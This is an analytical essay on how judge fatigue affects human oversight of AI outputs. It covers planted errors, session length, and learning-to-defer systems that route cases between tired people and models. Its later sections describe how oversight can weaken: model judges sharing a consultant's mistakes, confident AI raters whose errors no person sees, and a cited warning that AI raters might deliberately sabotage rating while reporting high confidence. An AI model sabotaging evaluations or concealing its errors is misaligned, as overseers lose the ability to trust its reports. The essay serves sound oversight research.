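An attention check detects a judge who has stopped reading but not one who skims. It can also miss a short lapse, as it did with some of the image labellers in Mou's analysis. A seeded error, which is a wrong AI output planted among ordinary cases, tests how well a judge catches real errors, as long as it is equally hard to spot. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the team will overestimate how many real errors its judges catch.

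Airports do something similar with threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the threat was not real. Real bombs are far too rare for airports to measure a screener's detection rate from them, so they use the inserted images instead. These images also give screeners feedback and something to find.

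They also change the behaviour they measure, because people are more willing to report a target when targets are common. Suppose that 1% of an AI's outputs are wrong. Suppose also that a judge has the d′ of 1.68 used in earlier examples, knows how common errors are, including planted ones, and considers a miss as bad as a false alarm. The formula for the best criterion then predicts the following.

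| Planted share of all cases | Total share of errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 6% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 11% | 34% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 80% | 20% |

A team that plants errors in 10% of cases would measure a detection rate of 34%, but the same judge would catch only 3% of errors if the team planted none. Planted errors make the judge more vigilant for as long as the team keeps adding them, but the measured rate does not apply to work without them. If the team planted errors in half of all cases, the judge would also reject a fifth of the correct outputs. Real people probably adjust less precisely than the formula assumes, so the table is a guide to the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

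The share of planted errors should stay the same all day. If a team planted more in the afternoon, judges might become more willing to report errors, and the rise in detection would look like recovery from fatigue. The planted errors should also resemble real ones in style. Otherwise, judges may learn to recognise them and check everything else less carefully.

Planting errors in only a small share of cases makes it harder to detect a decline in judges' performance. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the planted errors that judges catch takes about 290 planted errors early in the session and 290 late. If 5% of cases contain planted errors, that means 5,800 cases at each point, before allowing for differences between judges. Few teams could run this test on one judge, but a developer with hundreds of judges could run it on the group.

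A team can also pay judges a bonus for each planted error they catch, which gives them more reason to check. In the earlier example, a check found 60% of errors and felt like $1 worth of effort. If 5% of cases contain planted errors, the bonus must exceed about $33 for the bonus alone to make a check worthwhile, since 0.05 × 0.6 × $33 is about $1. If 10% do, about $17 is enough. Either way, the team pays roughly $1 per case, or $6 an hour at six cases an hour. It must also deduct something for false alarms, because a judge could otherwise collect every bonus by rejecting everything.

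Money is less certain to help late in a session. Robison and colleagues cite several studies in which rewards for good performance improved vigilance. In the one study of money in Prendez's review, people lost a small sum for each error. But earlier research found that the benefit of rewards was brief, so a bonus looks more promising for a difficult last half hour than for extending the day.

### How long a session should last

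In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue that employers should design work around the limits of attention instead of trying to train or motivate people to overcome them. They cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in work such as air traffic control, lifeguarding and military monitoring. In their view, a lapse after hours of monitoring is mainly a failure of design. They want research to compare measures that accommodate these limits, such as rotating people between tasks, with attempts to enhance attention.

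Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation helps a little, that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, and that nobody has proved attention has a fixed limit. Their argument is strongest for people who passively watch for rare failures and applies less well to a judge who reads debates at their own pace.

They also report that vigilance research has produced no agreed limits on continuous monitoring. Some industries do set limits. Accounts of the European Union's aviation security rules usually give a maximum of 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. That suits a task in which each image takes seconds, but a judge would finish only about two debates in 20 minutes, and the breaks would take up a third of the paid time.

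Radiology offers little more guidance. *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* (Alexander, Waite and colleagues, 2022) states that research has not yet quantified how workload or duty hours affect accuracy. When one radiology department cut its residents' overnight shifts from 12 hours to 10, the rate of major errors in their preliminary readings fell from 1.0% to 0.5%, but other things may have changed at the same time. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours off after it. Correction rates there stayed stable late in the night, but the rest periods may not be the reason, because the night staff also had a lighter load of about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day.

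Feeling tired is a poor guide to performance, which is a drawback of letting judges stop when they feel tired. In *Performance and Physiological Predictors of Cognitive Fatigue*, 13 people completed four 15-minute visual search sessions within an hour and a half. They reported growing fatigue, yet they responded faster without making more errors. The researchers suspect that learning hid the effects of fatigue.

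Without a general rule, a team can work out the best length from its own data. The figures in this example are invented. Each session starts with half an hour of paid set-up, for reading the instructions again and doing practice cases. The judge then decides six cases an hour, with accuracy of 75% in the first hour, 72% in the second, 67% in the third and 60% in the fourth. Since a guesser is right half the time, the number of correct judgments above chance per paid hour is

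Y = 6 × [(a₁ − 0.5) + … + (aₕ − 0.5)] / (h + u),

where h is the number of hours of judging, aₕ is accuracy in hour h and u is the set-up time in hours.

| Hours of judging | Accuracy in the last hour | Correct judgments above chance | Paid hours | Per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.82 | 2.5 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 67% | 3.84 | 3.5 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 60% | 4.44 | 4.5 | 0.99 |

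The best session length is two hours. Adding another hour helps only if it yields more than the average so far, and the third hour yields 1.02, compared with an average of 1.13. The best length depends on the set-up time, because a longer session spreads that time over more cases. Two hours is best when set-up takes between about 8 and 46 minutes. One hour is better if set-up is shorter than that, and three hours is better if it is longer.

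A break can also change which session length gives the highest yield. Suppose the judge works for two hours, takes a paid 20-minute break and works for two more. If the break fully restores accuracy, the yield is 1.17 per paid hour, which is higher than stopping after two hours because the break takes less time than another set-up. If the break recovers only half of the lost accuracy, the yield is 1.04. The break has to recover about 84% of the lost accuracy to match the two-hour session, and the evidence on short breaks gives little reason to expect that much.

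This measure treats one very reliable judgment as equal to several weak ones. If a team combines several judges' answers to each case, the value of a judgment grows roughly with the square of its margin above chance, so a 60% judgment is worth only about a sixth as much as a 75% one. With this weighting, a two-hour session is still best for set-up times from about 17 minutes to nearly two hours. A developer that trains a model on individual judgments might set a minimum accuracy instead, since four in ten judgments in the fourth hour are wrong.

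The best session length depends mostly on how accuracy declines. Krupinski's readers lost about three points over a whole day, far less than the 15 points in the example. If accuracy starts at 75% and falls by one point an hour, the best session has five hours of judging and yields 1.25 per paid hour. Any length from three to eight hours comes within about 3% of that, so a team could choose three or four hours to guard against a steeper decline and lose very little. To tell whether accuracy in the fourth hour is nearer 60% or 72%, the team would need about 125 judgments from that hour, which 21 judges could supply in one day.

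## Assigning cases according to the judge's current reliability

A team whose judge is tiring can end the session, or continue it and change who decides which cases. Machine learning researchers call the second approach learning to defer, where a system decides case by case whether a model or a person answers. Most of these systems treat the person as equally reliable all day.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used such a fixed rule to check facts in answers from Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with its most common verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of several people replaced the AI's. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone and 80.6% for people alone.

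The gain came from the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, where it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The researchers picked the threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. When people also saw the evidence the AI found, the combination reached 91.3%.

In a later round, individual ratings made by people in this pool without AI help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. With a threshold chosen for the first round, these more practised people would probably have received too few cases.

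### The rule when the person changes

If the person's reliability varies, the system should send case x to the person at time t when

P(person is right about x at time t) ≥ P(model's best answer to x is right).

Suppose the model has an 83% chance of being right about a debate. A judge who gets 90% of such debates right in the morning and 80% in the afternoon should decide it in the morning but not in the afternoon. The system has to estimate both the model's and the judge's chances of being right, so it needs a model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right.

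Mou and colleagues point out that tracking fatigue helps only if the person is sometimes more reliable than the model and sometimes less. People led the model by 12 points in Khan's debates, so a judge who lost three points over a day, like Krupinski's radiologists, would still be well ahead on average. With a stronger model, the same loss could mean that the model should decide instead of the person.

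### Counting the workload

Each case that a person decides also makes them a little more tired for the next one. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that takes this into account. A counter, m, starts each session at zero. It goes up by one when the person gets a case and stays the same when the model answers. The person's accuracy, w, rises during a warm-up and then declines:

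w = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × (m / pL)², while m is at most pL

w = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + e^(k(m − qL))), after that.

Here w₀ is the starting accuracy, w₁ the peak and w₂ the floor. L is the number of cases in the session, including those the model answers. Accuracy peaks after pL cases, the decline is half complete after qL, and k sets how steep the decline is. In the paper's first example, w₀ is 0.9, w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.7, p is 0.05, q is 0.375 and k is 0.1. The curve gives these values for L = 100.

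| Cases the person has judged | 0 | 5 | 20 | 37.5 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

With a curve like this, choosing the more accurate judge for each case does not always produce the most correct decisions over the session. Suppose 100 cases arrive in random order, half easy and half hard. The model gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, and the person's accuracy follows the curve on both. The case-by-case rule gives the person all of the first 31 cases, because the person's accuracy is at least 90% until then, and only the hard ones afterwards. About 88 of the 100 decisions are right. If the person gets only the hard cases from the start, about 90 are right, because the person is less tired when the last hard cases arrive.

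FALCON learns to make such trade-offs by practising on simulated sessions, with a reward for every correct decision. The team sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's average share of the cases. Training adds a growing penalty for sending cases to the person when that share is above the upper limit, and for not sending them when it is below the lower limit. Limits of 55% and 65% leave the model with about 40% of the cases. The limits apply to the average over many sessions, so a judge could still exceed the upper one on a given day. In oversight the lower limit may matter more, because it stops the model from deciding nearly all the cases.

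Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four older methods on four sets of images. They varied the model's share of the cases from none to all and averaged accuracy over that range. On everyday photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best older method scored 71.0. On the other three sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

FALCON's lead was larger when the simulated person tired faster. When the researchers trained every method on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points with a person who barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. With the person who barely tired, dividing the cases did no better than leaving them all to one party.

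All the people in these experiments were simulated. In one test, Zhang's team simulated answers using a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The counter adds one for every case, easy or hard, and a lunch break does not lower it. A judge who gets only the cases that are difficult for the model would probably tire faster than the counter implies. FALCON also doesn't use the judge's recent mistakes, so it can't detect when a particular judge is performing worse than usual.

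### Tracking recent correctness

Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the person's recent record. A neural network assigns each image to the person or the model, based on the image and whether the person's last known answer was right. It gets this feedback only on images it sent to the person, so it keeps using the last result while the model is answering.

Most of the tests simulated people with the accuracy curves of three image labellers, workers 454, 1004 and 54 in the CIFAR-10H data. The table shows how many percentage points the system gained over a fixed rule that ignored time.

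| Worker | Simulated answers | Simulated, no feedback | Real answers | 95% interval for real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| 1004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| 54 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.9 |

Without the feedback, the system lost at most 0.36 points. A simpler version that used only each image's position in the sequence did about as well as the network. Most of the gain therefore came from having learned when each worker's accuracy usually fell. This worked because the simulated workers' accuracy followed the same curve in testing as in training. When the researchers lowered a worker's accuracy by an extra 15 points for five images, feedback helped more, adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points, but the system's lead over the fixed rule shrank.

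For the tests with real answers, Mou's team replayed the 200 answers that each worker had given. Real people make more mistakes on difficult images, whereas the simulated workers were equally likely to get any image wrong at a given moment. The gains were similar, which suggests that this simplification made little difference. But worker 1004's gain of 1.8 percentage points amounts to fewer than four answers out of 200. The intervals are wide because each worker gave so few answers, and worker 54's interval includes zero.

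The replay is also a weaker test than it looks. The images were new to the system, but it had trained on accuracy curves from the same 200 answers, so it had already learned roughly when worker 1004 would stop paying attention. A stricter test would train the system on one session and replay another by the same person.

Mou's team simulated a radiologist using Vosshenrich's curves. A decline of realistic size was too small to change which cases the system should send to the radiologist, so the team amplified the swings within each day by a factor of three or six, which they describe as a stress test. The system then did better than the fixed rule, but the need to amplify the swings suggests that ordinary fatigue is often too small to make much difference to how such a system should assign cases.

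### When the model is what people are checking

All these systems require an estimate of how often the model is right. For photographs, researchers can get one by comparing the model's answers with the correct labels. In oversight, people judge the AI's answers because nobody yet knows whether the AI is reliable. A team that gives a tired judge's cases to the AI is therefore assuming the reliability that the judging was supposed to test.

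In a consultancy, giving the case to the consultant means accepting its answer. A different model could act as the judge, but it may make the same mistakes as the consultant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges rated less accurate models too highly, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge shared many errors, so passing cases from one to the other helped little.

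The rule can give a bad result even when a team knows how accurate each judge is. When the consultant is right 90% of the time, the evening judge from the earlier example is 81% accurate and catches 45% of the errors. Suppose a model judge accepts 98% of the right answers but also 70% of the wrong ones, because it shares many of the consultant's mistakes. It is 91% accurate, so under the rule it gets the cases, and the share of errors caught falls to 30%.

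The rule goes wrong here because it counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. With these figures, the tired judge is the better choice once a missed error counts about eight times as much as a false alarm. Weighting the mistakes this way helps, but the team still has to know how many errors the model judge misses. The team can estimate this from planted errors.

Relying on the AI's confidence is another weakness. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. No person would see those under the 62% rule. The researchers also warn that future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the rating process, and a model doing so would be unlikely to report low confidence. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their system can reduce human oversight by taking over more cases, and want experts to be able to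 override it.

A model judge can still be useful if its only role is to add human review. For example, it could flag doubtful cases for a second person to read, without closing any case itself.

### A rested judge, a later date or a sample

Suppose that 24 cases arrive each day, with errors spread evenly over the day, and a judge decides six cases an hour. The judge catches 80% of the errors in the first two hours and 50% in the next two. The team has several options for the last 12 cases.

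| Last 12 cases of the day | Errors caught, out of all 24 cases | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge continues | 65% | 7 errors in 20 get through |
| A rested judge takes over | 80% | a second person and another set-up |
| They wait until morning | 80%, some a day late | a backlog that grows by 12 cases a day |
| Nobody reviews them | 40% | most errors get through |

Handing the cases to a rested judge catches the most errors without delay and keeps people doing the checking. It requires staggered hours, because judges who all start at nine will tire at about the same time. The handover should come between cases, or the second judge has to repeat the first one's reading. Judges can also differ in their standards, so some cases should go to both.

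Mou and colleagues suggest keeping a separate record for each person and sending every case to whoever is currently most reliable. Debate judges' records would be too short for this, because a score on ten or so cases is mostly noise. The number of hours since each judge last rested is probably a better guide, at least until the team has data on how individual judges tire.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assigning cases to a changing group of experts when the only feedback is whether the chosen expert was right. The method chooses at random in a small share of cases, so it can detect when an expert it had stopped choosing has recovered. Under certain assumptions, its average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule, but halving the guaranteed limit on the gap between them can take eight times as many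 cases. The method therefore suits a service that handles very many decisions better than a team of 20 judges.

Postponing cases works when a quiet day follows a busy one. It also suits research and training data better than an AI agent waiting for permission to act. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) counts delay against the system, because every case the system sends to people lengthens the queue for the rest. In the example, the judge can decide only 12 cases a day while rested, so a team that postpones the other 12 each day has 60 waiting after five days. Software should choose which cases wait, because judges may put off the long ones.

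Reviewing only a random half of the cases catches fewer errors than letting the tired judge continue, because even a tired judge catches some. Reviewing fewer cases can catch more errors only if the system leaves out the cases least likely to be wrong, or if judges' accuracy falls very steeply as they tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires after checking 25 of a coding agent's actions. The reviewer missed 57% of the dangerous actions when every action was sent for review, and 42% got through when a filter sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

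Such a filter has the same weakness as the AI rater's confidence, since people never see the errors it lets through. A team can also give rested judges a random sample of the cases that the filter would let through. In the fact-checking study, a tenth of the sentences on which the AI was confident would be about 164, and the AI would have misjudged 12 or 13 of them. If the judges found all of these mistakes, the team could estimate the error rate among confident verdicts at about 8%, give or take 4 points.
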